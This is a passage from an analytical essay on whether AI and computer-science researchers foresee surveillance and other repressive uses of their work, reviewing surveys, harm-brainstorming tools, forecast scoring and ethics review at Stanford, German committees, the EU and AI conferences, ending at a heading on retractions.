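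Kaffee and colleagues also asked respondents to name harmful uses for each task they worked on, and to rate from 1 to 5 how vulnerable the task was to misuse. Surveillance and the oppression of marginalised groups were among the more frequent answers. But respondents gave low ratings to some tasks they linked with surveillance. Information extraction, which pulls names, dates and events out of text, averaged 2.8, although they linked it with both surveillance and censorship. Text mining and search averaged 2.7, the lowest of any area, and surveillance was the only harm they named for it. Applications of language processing had the highest rating, 4.3, and the harms they named there were crime, oppression and manipulation.

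EMBERS, the US intelligence agencies' forecasting system, relied on this kind of extraction to identify the dates and places of planned protests. The respondents may have thought surveillance was possible but unlikely, or associated misuse mainly with criminals. Some areas had as few as three answers, so the ratings could also differ by chance.

The survey probably makes researchers look more attentive to misuse than they are. Of the 256 participants, 48 completed it, and most of the others stopped after the opening questions about themselves. Those who went on to the long list of questions about misuse were presumably more interested in it than the rest. Kaffee and colleagues also asked only about harmful purposes other than the main one, which leaves out some repressive uses. A researcher who designs patrol software for a police force could truthfully answer that it has no dual use, because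 the police would be using it for its main purpose.

### How researchers come to think about harm

The interviews by Do and colleagues help explain how people can neglect something they consider important. The team interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten research universities in North America for 30 to 45 minutes each. Half were doctoral students or postdocs. All did applied research, and nine worked mainly in AI or related areas. Eighteen recalled at least one unintended consequence of their own research.

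All 20 interviewees agreed that researchers should consider such consequences throughout a project, but none did so proactively. Ten said they did not spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none. They mostly considered consequences when a form required it, such as a grant application, an ethics application or a conference's impact statement. Otherwise the subject came up by chance, when someone raised a doubt in a lab meeting. These conversations sometimes affected the research, as when a doctoral student's adviser turned down an idea because it could have harmful uses.

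More often, researchers reacted after something had gone wrong. One changed topics after reading Reddit comments about a video of the project. Another released a demo of a language system, expecting few people to try it, and received more than a million inputs designed to make it misbehave. The researcher spent nights fixing the system and answering critics on Twitter.

Researchers are unlikely to learn about repressive uses from complaints. Critics on Reddit object to an offensive chatbot within days, but an interior ministry that adopts a published method has no reason to tell anyone. The people it watches may not know that it uses software, let alone whose research the software draws on.

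The interviewees gave two main reasons for not thinking ahead. First, they had no method, and several wanted guidance on when to stop and consider harm or which outside expert to ask. Second, junior researchers often relied on their advisers to notice problems, while several professors assumed that students had learned enough in ethics courses, so each group could leave the job to the other.

Researchers also cited career pressure as a reason for not considering the possible consequences of their work. One assistant professor described the temptation during a project as "I want to keep going", and a doctoral student said that considering consequences was never among the hurdles a project had to clear. An associate professor complained that machine-learning researchers could go from starting a project to a written paper in three months. A full professor did not blame junior faculty, who in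 his view lacked the time and "oxygen" to think about such questions.

Some interviewees thought their own work needed little scrutiny. Several believed their good intentions made harm less likely, and others thought nobody would bother to misuse a research prototype. One thought that anyone generating fake news on a large scale "probably wouldn't even have used our model". Do and colleagues found these views surprising, because they had chosen people whose research could reach the public, and all of them had worked in or with industry. Optimism about AI is common in the field. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 87 per cent of researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 per cent of the British public in an earlier poll.

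One doctoral student had worked on a computer-vision project that made it "easier for the NSA to spy on people", referring to the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications for the US government. The student came to terms with this because "that is kind of why they were funding us". Do and colleagues describe it as a consequence that the student neither anticipated nor reacted to. But the student's explanation suggests that the sponsor's purpose was known, though not when the student learned of it. If the student knew before the work began, this was a foreseen use that the student accepted, much as some of the anthropologists in Thailand had accepted theirs. Whether the use was also repressive depends on whom the agency watched, which the student did not say.

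Do and colleagues acknowledge that interviewees may try to give answers that make them look good. To put people at ease, they explained that the subject was new to computer science and asked about the lab's habits as well as the person's own. Any remaining bias would make researchers exaggerate their concern but is unlikely to make them invent neglect, so their admissions of neglect are more reliable than their unanimous agreement that consequences matter. The sample is too small and too carefully chosen to show how common this neglect is among computer scientists, especially outside North America.

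### How well these studies measure the gap

Kaffee and colleagues' 46 per cent and Grace and colleagues' 73 per cent come from different people answering different questions, so the difference between them does not measure the gap between general concern and foresight about one's own work. Only two studies, by Kaffee and colleagues and by Do and colleagues, asked the same researchers about both their attitudes and their habits, and they covered 68 people in total. Both found a clear gap between attitudes and habits, and their agreement gives the finding some support because one team used an anonymous form and the other spoke to people directly.

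Both studies measured how much attention researchers pay to harm. Researchers need to think about harm to foresee it, but one who thinks about misuse every day may think only of spam. Do and colleagues asked about unintended consequences of every kind, including good ones, so their interviews cannot show how many of the 20 researchers would have thought of use by a police force or a ministry if they had stopped to consider it. Measuring foresight directly would require asking researchers to say who might use a particular paper, against whom and how, and then comparing their answers with what happened.

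### Control over later uses

Researchers who foresee a harmful use may believe they can do nothing about it. Do and colleagues cite an earlier study by Widder and others, who interviewed contributors to open-source software for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos. The contributors felt unable to control what others did with their code, because open source means anyone may use it. Some of the people Do and colleagues interviewed also regarded later uses of their work as regrettable but not their responsibility.

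A forecast of misuse could have made a difference when the developers were deciding whether to publish the code, though they were right that they could not recall it once strangers had copied it. Feeling helpless may also discourage people from looking ahead, since there is little point in imagining a harm they don't expect to be able to prevent.

In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, two-thirds of the researchers thought that whoever builds an AI system should answer for what it does in the real world. Most respondents also wanted advanced AI models to be open source, so at least a sixth must have held both views. A developer who publishes a model openly cannot take it back from a security service, so these respondents would hold developers responsible for uses that the developers could no longer stop. They may have thought the risk worthwhile, since a majority of respondents also believed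 that the technology industry had too much say over AI research, and open models give others a way to work without it.

*Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's report and the first on O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, found that researchers wanted the public to take part once a technology is in use, but not in deciding what to build, and that they paid little attention to social science. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 55 per cent of the 671 people asked thought that concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

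Zeynep Tufekci, who warned about the disguised-face paper, and Hamid Khan, who warned about predictive policing, were outsiders to the research, and both spoke up after the researchers had published their methods. If the researchers had consulted someone like them at the start, they would probably have heard the same objections while they could still change the work.

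## Tests of methods that help researchers foresee harm

Few researchers can consult a critic like Tufekci or Khan before they publish, so several teams have built substitutes, including software, guided forms and panels of paid strangers, and tested whether people who used them named more harms. The results can help explain why researchers stay silent about repressive uses, because a good prompt should help those who haven't thought of such uses but change little for those who know about them and continue anyway.

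### Failures of imagination

*Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, a 2020 workshop paper by Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, sets out the thinking behind most of these tools. The title borrows a phrase from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who said forecasts go wrong through a failure of nerve, when people cannot believe that a new thing is possible, or a failure of imagination, when they accept that it is possible but don't picture its results fully. Boyarskaya and her colleagues thought AI researchers rarely had failures of nerve, since they expect AI to solve almost any problem, but often had failures of imagination.

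Researchers read the impact statements in 35 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2020. Some authors treated benefits to companies or governments as benefits in general, and used "harm" to mean an obstacle to deployment. Others considered harm only in connection with war, government or mass disaster, so they could rule it out because their work was "academic in nature". Some overlooked vulnerable people, who may never use the system that ranks or rates them.

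The paper presents failure of imagination as a conjecture. These statements do not prove it, because an author with something to lose might have written the same sentences. The paper recommends thinking through a particular setting, including who is affected, how much control they have and how the harm would come about. It also recommends talking to the people concerned. Later tools mostly automate the first recommendation.

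### Unfinished stories

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) described software that generates examples of harm from a short description of an AI system. A language model lists the people the system might affect, and the software pairs each of them with several kinds of error. It then turns each pair into an unfinished story. For example, the reader is a job applicant whom the system wrongly rejects and who may come to harm "because...". Paid online crowd workers and the language model GPT-3 write the endings.

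The team tested the method on hiring, lending, medical diagnosis, social media moderation and the monitoring of employees' messages. It collected 4,113 story endings from GPT-3 and 98 crowd workers, and judged 7 per cent to be nonsense or not a harm. For message monitoring, the crowd's endings covered an average of 13.7 distinct kinds of harm per affected group, GPT-3's covered 14.1, and the two sets together covered 19.2. But the combined set had six endings for each story instead of three, so more endings from either source alone would probably also have raised the count.

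Nine responsible AI professionals then listed harms for one of these systems unaided before looking at the software's list. All nine found sensible harms on it that they thought they would have missed. One had forgotten the moderators who read abusive posts all day. Hindsight bias usually makes people overestimate what they would have known, so these admissions are somewhat credible, although the interviewees may have wanted to be encouraging.

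AHA! is badly suited to foreseeing repression because each story begins with an error. No story would cover a face recogniser that correctly finds a demonstrator. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that they left out malicious uses, including "undemocratic" ones. In their pilot, when a story did not specify what would follow from the system's output, both the crowd workers and GPT-3 wrote about bad uses of the system. The team wanted consequences instead, so it added wording that specified how the system was used. This steered the crowd workers away from anticipating misuse, which researchers often fail to do themselves.

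These ordinary people were not necessarily the ones at risk, either. They all lived in North America, and only 15 per cent of those who answered said that an AI system had ever harmed them.

### A catalogue of past harms

*BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) uses real cases instead of invented ones. It searches four technology magazines for articles about the harmful effects of a technology, then uses a language model to summarise each effect and sort it under a heading such as politics or health. Pang had also worked on the interviews in which computer scientists said they had no good way of anticipating consequences.

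Nine researchers who worked on social media, voice assistants or virtual reality listed the undesirable consequences of their field in three rounds. On average, they named 6.11 from memory, added 3.88 by searching online, and added another 7.00 with a tool called BLIP. BLIP was at a disadvantage because it always came last, when the researchers had already run out of ideas, but copying a consequence from a screen is easier than thinking of one. They also spent the longest on BLIP. Per minute, they named 0.81 consequences from memory, 0.67 with BLIP and 0.47 by searching. Pang and colleagues did not test whether the researchers could name more harms afterwards without the tool.

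In a second study, six doctoral students used BLIP on their own projects, with no comparison condition. On average, they took 13 minutes and saved 7.67 relevant articles. All six thought it would be useful to others in their area, but only four thought it useful for their own project, and three expected to use it again. Two students, one working on robots and the other on wearable sensors, doubted that thinking about such consequences was their job. A catalogue of consequences cannot settle that doubt. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a study of using memorable stories to engage reluctant practitioners, takes its title from the same attitude.

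### Warnings beside the prompt

The most careful of these trials tested Farsight (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), a tool that appears beside the window where someone writes instructions for a language model. It shows news reports of related AI failures, and a model suggests possible uses, the people affected and the harms to them. The user can edit or extend these suggestions.

The 42 participants all worked for one large technology company, in roles including engineer and product manager. Each listed the possible harms of an email summariser unaided, then practised on a different product with Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or an existing written guide, with 14 people in each group. They then listed the harms of an article summariser, again unaided. Those who had used Farsight named 2.42 more harms than before and those who had used Farsight Lite named 3.00 more,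 while the group with the guide named 0.14 fewer. People who used either version of Farsight had therefore learned something they could use without it, at least for the next few minutes, but the study did not include a later test.

Seven raters, four of whom had co-written the paper, rated the harms on the longer lists as no more likely or severe than those on the shorter lists. They did not know which tool had produced which harm. But the raters barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, one participant had suggested that a bad summary might damage a journalist's reputation, and three raters scored the likelihood of this as 1, 4 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 4.

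A change in how participants reasoned may matter more for foreseeing repression than the number of harms they named. At first, most participants started from ways the software could fail. After using any of the three tools, more of them started from who might use it and for what. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), an analysis of publicly reported incidents, suggests that starting from users and their purposes is better. Most of the incidents harmed people who had not chosen to deal with the system, and the most common causes of their harm were the ways people used it, not its mistakes.

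### Guided forms and newer tools

Farsight's users were mostly building products. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan, 2024) presents a form for researchers at companies, developed with 25 such researchers and 16 people experienced in impact assessment. The form has 16 questions, lists governments among the groups that might use or be affected by the work, and distinguishes harms caused by intended use, accidental misuse and deliberate abuse.

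Fifteen research interns at a large American technology company tried the form for a week and spent an average of 81 minutes on it. Their answers averaged about 800 words, compared with 169 for a NeurIPS statement in 2020, though the form has many more questions. They rated its help in finding negative effects at 4.07 out of 5. One intern had assumed that a tool for blind people could do no harm, but reconsidered while filling in the form. Eight of the 15 would not commit to using it again, and half thought it too long or were unsure. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the interns would have done as well by writing for 81 minutes without the form.

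Deng and colleagues also heard evidence that a lack of imagination only partly explains poor assessments. One of their experts recalled that assessments improved drastically once researchers knew that their managers and some senior executives would read them, so those researchers could evidently have done better before. But the same readers might also discourage an employee from writing that a profitable customer is a police force with a bad record.

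Newer methods rely more on language models. According to *RiskLens* (2026), a tool called ExploreGen lists possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk categories of the EU's AI Act. Because it starts from uses, it could in principle propose a repressive one. *ECHO* (2025) is closer to AHA!. It pairs types of bias with the people affected, and then both humans and models pick the resulting harms from a fixed list. Like AHA!, it doesn't cover the harm an accurate system can do when someone misuses it.

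*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) gives the instructions for a model that joins a team's discussion and proposes a "specific, actionable" risk in under ten words. "Creates bias in the system" counts as a bad answer. That limit can leave enough room to name a user, a target and an act, as in "police use it to identify masked protesters", but not to say when the harm might happen or how likely it is.

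### Governments and the people left out

In two of the trials, a participant thought of state repression for the first time. In Pang and colleagues' first study, a social media expert who had already listed 17 consequences learned from BLIP that governments can censor people by deleting controversial topics, which the expert had "totally missed". One of Farsight's testers admitted to having "an American-centric point of view" at first and not having "even conceived of the government using this to monitor my phone", and added that it could happen in other places.

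These are single remarks, and none of the teams counted how often governments came up. Both people also named a general danger rather than a use of their own research. Censorship of social media was already well known by 2024, which is why a magazine could supply it as an example. BLIP draws on American technology magazines written in English, so its catalogue has the poorest coverage of countries where repression is worst and reporting is hardest.

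Most of the people whom participants said they had overlooked were close to the product, such as rival job applicants, an applicant's family or content moderators, while people under state surveillance are further from it.

### Counting harms

Nearly all these studies measured how many harms people named, how varied those harms were, or how useful people found the tool. A longer list of harms is not necessarily a better forecast, and if a tool led authors to attach a warning to every paper, the warnings would not help an ethics committee decide which papers need scrutiny.

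*Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* trained models on news coverage to write about possible harms, and rated the results for coherence, structure, relevance and plausibility. These ratings do not show whether the models can foresee real harms, because a plausible harm may never happen and some harms that did happen would have seemed far-fetched beforehand. Few people in 1957 would have found it plausible that Condominas's village study would reach American soldiers.

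*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares predictions with events by applying the same labels to risks that companies disclose and to 1,901 real AI incidents. It also records whether a company is writing about its own AI, other people's AI or AI in general, which roughly separates foresight about one's own work from general concern. But it covers companies' disclosures, not research papers, and matching labels can show only that a type of harm occurred, not that a particular prediction came true.

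### A forecast that can be scored

Suppose a team is about to release a program that recognises the same person on different cameras by clothes and bag. Instead of warning that "this could threaten privacy", the team could write this:

> We estimate a 3 per cent probability that, by 31 December 2031, a court ruling, official document or newspaper report will show that a police force used our code, or a product built on it, to identify people at a political demonstration.

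This forecast specifies the user, the use, the people affected, the deadline and the evidence that would settle the matter. At the deadline, someone who had no part in the paper checks the records and scores the forecast. A common method is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The team would score 0.0009 if no such use came to light and 0.9409 if one did. A forecaster who believes the chance is q gets the best expected score by stating exactly q, so exaggerating does not help.

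A single score is weak evidence of foresight, since an event with a 3 per cent chance sometimes happens, so judging foresight takes many papers, including harmless ones. In a hypothetical example, four forecasters assess 200 papers, four of which police later use against demonstrators. The last column of the table uses the logarithmic score, another common rule. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

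| Forecaster | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every paper 50 per cent | 0.2500 | 0.693 |
| Gives every paper 0 per cent | 0.0200 | infinite |
| Gives every paper 2 per cent | 0.0196 | 0.098 |
| Gives 20 papers 20 per cent, including three of the four, and the rest 0.5 per cent | 0.0180 | 0.074 |

The last forecaster flagged a tenth of the papers and caught three-quarters of the repressive uses, which shows real foresight. Yet its Brier score is only slightly better than that of the forecaster who never warns about anything, because repressive uses are rare and "no" is nearly always right. The logarithmic score separates the two sharply because it gives an infinite penalty for calling an event impossible when it then happens. Researchers therefore need to choose the scoring rule before they see the results. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study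 of forecasts by language models, also warns that someone could pick a scoring rule to hide or expose a model's ability.

Old papers would allow a quicker test than waiting until 2031. Volunteers could read papers from 2015 without knowing how they were later used and write forecasts for the following ten years. A language model could do the same for thousands of papers if its training data ended before the events being forecast. Otherwise, its forecasts might repeat outcomes already in that data.

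Secrecy would still distort the scores. When a forecast is about what public records will show, a hidden use counts as no use. Forecasters would therefore score better when predicting the actions of London's police, which courts and newspapers report, than those of a security service in a country without free courts or a free press.

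## Ethics review by universities, funders and conferences

Universities, funders and conferences are harder for researchers to ignore than a brainstorming tool, because they control permission, money and publication. American universities already have institutional review boards, but federal rules keep these boards from considering repressive uses of the research.

### What review boards leave out

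The US government set up institutional review boards to protect research participants after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues point out in *ESR* (2021) that a board weighing risks "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained" in a study. Delmos Jones feared one such effect, that officials would use published village studies to plan the removal of Thai hill peoples.

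A team at an American university might download 100,000 portraits that people have posted publicly under their own names, and train a program to recognise faces half hidden by scarves. The university's ethics board would need to review the project only if it involved a "human subject". Since 1981, according to the National Academies' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language*, this has meant a living person from whom researchers obtain data by intervention or interaction, or about whom they obtain identifiable private information. The team would not have interacted with the people pictured, and public portraits are hardly private, so the university may well decide that the project involves no human subjects and needs no review. Even if it decides otherwise, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2018) exempts most research that reuses identifiable information already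 available to the public.

If a team photographs volunteers, as Singh and colleagues did for their paper on identifying disguised faces, an American university's ethics board would ask whether the volunteers had consented and how the lab would store the pictures. It would not consider what might happen to a demonstrator who covers their face with a scarf, because that person takes no part in the study.

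Without the clause on long-range effects, a board could block a study of whether long prison sentences deter crime because its members disliked the laws that might follow. One could argue that a police force adopting a program within a year is not a "long-range" effect, but in practice boards read the clause more broadly. Deng and colleagues write that boards purposely avoid judging the dangers that findings pose to society. According to Kaffee and colleagues, machine-learning projects usually reach a board only when they involve human annotators or subjects. Microsoft's research division has run a broader review since 2013, but few institutions have copied it.

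Several bodies now ask the question that the boards leave out. To stop a repressive use, a reviewer would have to act before the data and code exist, have some power to refuse, and know how police and security services behave. The table shows whether each body's reviewers meet these conditions and whether they are known to have caught such a use.

| Reviewer | When it acts | Power to refuse | Knowledge of state practice | Repressive uses caught |
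|---|---|---|---|---|
| US review boards | Before the study | Yes | Not required | None, since later uses are outside their remit |
| Stanford's panel | Before the grant is paid | Can advise the funder to refuse | Professors from many fields | Two cases described, both raised first by the researchers |
| German committees | When a researcher asks for advice | None | Weak on foreign states | None among the cases described |
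| EU ethics experts | Between scientific evaluation and funding | Yes, very rarely used | Varies with the experts | Not counted separately |
| AI conferences | After the paper is written | Yes, rarely used on ethical grounds | Varies with the reviewers | None among the cases described |

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

At Stanford, researchers who apply for a grant from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI must attach a statement, usually about a page long, that describes the main risks to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. They must also set out principles that anyone in their field could follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them. Bernstein and colleagues, who created the process, added the part on reducing risks because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

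The institute chooses the proposals it would like to fund and passes them to a panel of professors in subjects such as computer science, history, medicine and political science. Two professors read each proposal, one from a related field and one from another field, and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the proposals with the highest scores. Some applicants receive only comments, while others must reply, sometimes more than once. The panel can recommend against funding if the answers do not satisfy it. The institute makes the final decision, but it pays nothing until the process is over.

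In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked the researchers on all six large projects and ten of the small ones to reply, and it eventually supported every project. For 26 of the 35 small projects, it raised a risk that the researchers had left out, most often harm to a minority or another particular group.

The dual-use figures are more relevant to repression, because the team's example of dual use was mass surveillance by an authoritarian government. Researchers raised dual use in 10 of the 35 statements, and panellists raised it in 8 responses. The panellists' figure counts only risks missing from the statements, so about half of the projects received a dual-use warning, and nearly half of those warnings came from the panel. This is some of the best evidence that outside readers notice misuse that researchers do not mention, although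 dual use also includes misuse by criminals and companies.

One of the small projects shows how the process handles state surveillance. Earth and computer scientists wanted to train models on overhead images for sustainability work. They wrote that military and intelligence organisations in authoritarian states might use the models for mass surveillance, but that such states already had the data to build their own. The panel replied that naming a malicious use does nothing to prevent it. It suggested gathering evidence on how states currently watched people in each area, which might have shown whether the models would make any difference. But it did not require an answer, and the project went ahead.

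The other project was about sensing stress in people at work. The researchers named repressive governments and oppressive employers as possible users, and promised to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, they replied by describing how they would protect their own data, which would not restrain a government that built its own sensors. They then agreed to explain the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. Readers of those papers would at least learn of the danger, but a government could still leave the features out.

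In both cases the researchers had thought of a repressive user before the panel replied, presumably because they had to write a statement. One engineer told the interviewers that the team set aside two hours for "coming up with bad ways of using this technology" because it did not want to look careless to the panel.

Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey about the review, and 58 per cent of them said it had influenced their design. All were willing to go through it again, although 37 per cent of those whom the panel had not asked to reply would do so only if required. In interviews about 15 projects, four people could name a specific change. One had rebuilt the main research question around privacy. Another interviewee said the panel's advice came too late, because the project had already collected its data. The survey had no comparison group, and a few people had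 applied partly because of the ethics review, so the figures probably make the review look better than it was.

By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, according to Stanford HAI's (2024) letter to the National Science Foundation. Motivated misuse came up in 61 per cent of projects, and loss of privacy through surveillance and data collection in 45 per cent. A warning that common does not help a funder identify which projects the police will want to use, so any value must lie in the details. The panel tells the funder when it thinks a project's benefits do not outweigh its risks, but the letter gives no figure for how often this has happened.

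Stanford HAI still requires the statement, and the panel's recommendation is one of the selection criteria for its *2026 Seed Grants*. Most other American funders ask for less. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that funders usually ask how a project will benefit society, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm. A 2022 law directed the National Science Foundation to include ethical and social risks in its review of proposals. In 2024 NSF asked the public how to do this, and has since archived the request.

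### Advisory committees in Germany

German universities have built a much larger but weaker system. In 2014 the country's main research funder, the DFG, and its national academy, the Leopoldina, called for careful handling of "security-relevant" research, meaning work that someone could misuse to harm people's dignity, life, health or freedom, among other things. This definition is broad enough to include a program that helps secret police find dissidents. By September 2024 at least 122 German committees advised researchers on such work and served more than 300 institutions, according to Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert (2024), in *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation*.

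Local committees that review security-relevant research at German institutions discussed at least 124 cases between 2016 and 2023 and advised outright against nine. Their advice is not binding. The officials responsible for such research at these institutions estimated on average that fewer than half of their colleagues knew of the local committee, so many projects that deserve attention probably never reach one.

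Committees reported at least 30 projects for 2022 and 2023. Only two were identified as computer science, although the subject of 15 is unknown. The committees advised against two projects entirely. They judged one, in energy research, to be a collaboration on arms, and the other had Chinese partners known to work with the Chinese military. Both decisions concerned a partner the committee could look up. This resembles the duty in the anthropologists' code to judge a sponsor by its record, and is much easier than working out what a stranger might do with a published method.

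Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert illustrate the danger in AI with a 2018 paper by Wang and Kosinski, who trained a neural network on portraits of openly gay and straight people to predict other people's sexual orientation. They warn that someone could use such a program to acquire this information illegally, for example in countries where homosexuality is a crime. They identify the target and the act but only hint at who would use the program, and their warning came six years after the paper's publication. Their report presents the case as a teaching example, and there is no sign that a German committee reviewed the work.

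Officials increasingly want the committees to assess cooperation with countries such as China. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert doubt that the committees are equipped for this, since it requires detailed knowledge of another country's research system and the political influence on it. They suggest that committees make a first assessment and then pass such cases to specialised authorities. In December 2025 the federal and state governments agreed on the outlines of a national platform for research security, according to the University of Jena's *Establishment of a national platform for research safety*. The platform could give committees better information about foreign partners, but its main purpose is to protect German research rather than to protect people abroad from its uses.

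### The European Union's question about misuse

Applicants for EU research funding assess the ethics of their own proposals, and independent experts then check those assessments. The experts can clear a project, set conditions or send it for a deeper assessment. The EU can reject a proposal on ethical grounds but very rarely does.

The European Commission's advice to applicants is unusually direct about repression. *Potential misuse of research* (European Commission, 2021) lists research on "surveillance technologies that could curtail human rights and civil liberties" among the work most vulnerable to misuse. In slides on the procedure, the European Commission (2021) adds profiling methods that others could use to "stigmatise, discriminate against, harass or intimidate people". This guidance would clearly cover a project on recognising people across cameras.

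The European Commission's ethics self-assessment has had a separate section on AI since 2021. According to *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021), the section also applies to teams that only use AI, because the way people deploy a system can change its ethical character. A team that buys face-recognition software to study crowd movement in a station would therefore have to consider the ethics of that software.

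The Commission treats misuse by terrorists, or for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, as a security matter with a separate procedure. It leaves surveillance to the ethics experts, who discuss it under AI, personal data or whichever other heading fits. This means that people who think about rights consider the question, but their comments are spread across headings, which makes it hard to count how often an expert has raised a repressive use.

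Older figures show how many ethical issues applicants leave out in general. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) covers 4,936 proposals from 2016 to 2019 that ethics experts had cleared only on conditions. The applicants had declared about 8,000 ethical issues, and the experts found about 18,300. In the physical sciences and engineering, the experts found more than three times as many as the applicants had declared.

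These ratios exaggerate the gap, because the study left out proposals where the experts were satisfied from the start. Most of the issues concerned human participants, personal data, animals, safety and work outside the EU, and only a small share concerned misuse or military use. The figures therefore show that outside experts fill in a checklist more fully than applicants do, but they don't show that the experts can foresee what an interior ministry will do. In the study's two fellowship and training programmes, more than 99 per cent of the experts' requirements had to be met only after researchers signed the grant agreement, when the funder had less power over them.

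### Flags at AI conferences

Conferences review research last, after universities and funders. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, reviewers can tick a box to flag a paper for ethics review. Nishi and colleagues counted 2,498 flagged submissions from 2022 to 2026, with the annual number rising from 107 to 1,100. Some of this increase must reflect the growth of the conference itself.

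Authors withdrew, or ICLR rejected, 1,857 of the flagged papers. ICLR rejects most submissions, so this does not show how many failed on ethical grounds. Rejections that are clearly about ethics seem to be rare. In 2021, the NeurIPS organisers accepted several papers only on condition that the authors dealt with an ethical problem, and rejected one.

An ethics concern has little influence when most reviewers are discussing something else. In most of the 25 review histories Nishi and colleagues read closely, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical problem. One submitting author compared peer review to a coin flip. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still change their scores, then dropped them after a rejection and sent the paper to another conference, whose reviewers might never learn of the concern.

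Some of the authors the team followed changed the research itself before resubmitting. They removed identifying details, obtained consent or added safety tests, which mostly helps the people in the data and the users of the system. Limits on who could obtain the method would do more for a demonstrator whom the police might later identify with it, and some authors had changed their plans for access or release. The team could not trace projects abandoned because of a flag, so it may have underestimated the effect.

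Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit, and that conferences review the ethics of a project before its authors write the full paper. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) mainly proposes that authors use an institutional review board wherever one is available, which would do little about repressive use, for the reasons given above. Its more promising suggestion is that conferences recruit experts for authors to consult. These could include people who have studied the police.

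### Objections to wider review

Many researchers fear for academic freedom if a committee can stop work because of what others might do with it. One Stanford researcher argued that ethical worries about a project's results make it more important to study. One panellist wanted to veto several projects, which suggests that the fear has some basis. Bernstein and colleagues reply that researchers the panel turns down can seek funding elsewhere, though they admit this answer would be weaker if every funder adopted the system. They recommend publishing the principles that reviewers apply. The German committees avoid the problem by only giving advice, but a researcher who wants to build a tool for an interior ministry can ignore the advice.

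Review is also limited because researchers can go elsewhere. The disguised-face paper named no sponsor, and a funder's panel cannot stop a project it isn't asked to fund. Conference reviewers would have seen the paper only after the team had taken the photographs and trained the network.

Some AI research groups go from an idea to a paper in three months. German committees take between one week and three months to answer an enquiry, and a group that waits three months could lose its lead. Stanford's process is easier to fit in, because researchers are already waiting for a funding decision, and none of those interviewed wanted a shorter statement. Reading hundreds of proposals would be more work for the professors on the panel than for the applicants. Bernstein and colleagues think staff or junior researchers could sort the proposals first, so that the panel reads only about half of them.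 Stanford HAI suggests that large funders add one or two ethics reviewers to their existing panels.

A deeper objection is that reviewers cannot predict the future any better than researchers can. Bernstein and colleagues concede that their Stanford panel "will not be an oracle", and no study has checked any of these bodies' warnings against what later happened. Reviewers can still be useful without being better forecasters. The National Academies committee argues in *Fostering Responsible Computing Research* that groups with more varied disciplines, backgrounds and home countries are more likely to notice mistaken assumptions, and the Stanford panel did raise dual use where applicants had not. Guston argues in *NSF CHIPS and Science Act Request for Information Response* (2025) that anticipation is "an effort to be made through systematic inquiry", and that people should perhaps drop the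 phrase "unanticipated risks". On this view, a panel that says it could not have foreseen a use should first show that it tried to.

Existing panels do not yet have the mix of members most needed to foresee repressive uses. Stanford's first panel consisted entirely of professors, and its founders regretted that it included nobody from the affected communities. A lawyer who has defended arrested protesters would know which records police search and what they do with a match, while a philosopher or an engineer might have to guess.

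Reviewers could also learn from their mistakes by looking back at the research they approved. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that approval in advance has become a box-ticking exercise for some researchers, and that institutions should also review studies after they finish. Stanford planned to ask grant holders for yearly updates. To find repressive uses, reviewers would have to check years later and look at patents and police contracts as well as the researchers' own reports.

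A state that is likely to use AI research for repression may also control the ethics review. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert describe China's research system as under comprehensive political control, and a committee in such a system could hardly tell a security ministry that its project violated people's rights. It might instead block scholars who study the ministry's surveillance. A written list of possible repressive uses could also suggest new ones to officials, although a ministry with its own engineers would seldom need the suggestions.

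Foreign funders, co-authors and conferences can apply their own standards to work from such countries, as the German committees did with the Chinese partners, but they have no say over research that a government pays for and keeps at home. Democratic governments are not necessarily better reviewers when their own interests are at stake. The US council that vetted social science after Project Camelot asked mainly whether a study would embarrass the government. In 2024 the European Commission consulted on options that included opening its civilian research programme to military uses. If it chose that option, it would be asking applicants about misuse while encouraging some of the work most open to misuse.

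## Withholding, retraction and limits on use

Ethics reviewers can change a project before publication. Afterward, a journal can retract the paper, the authors can take down their data, and a company can cut off people who misuse its model. These later steps come late, but by then somebody has often noticed how a state might use the work.

### Retractions over consent

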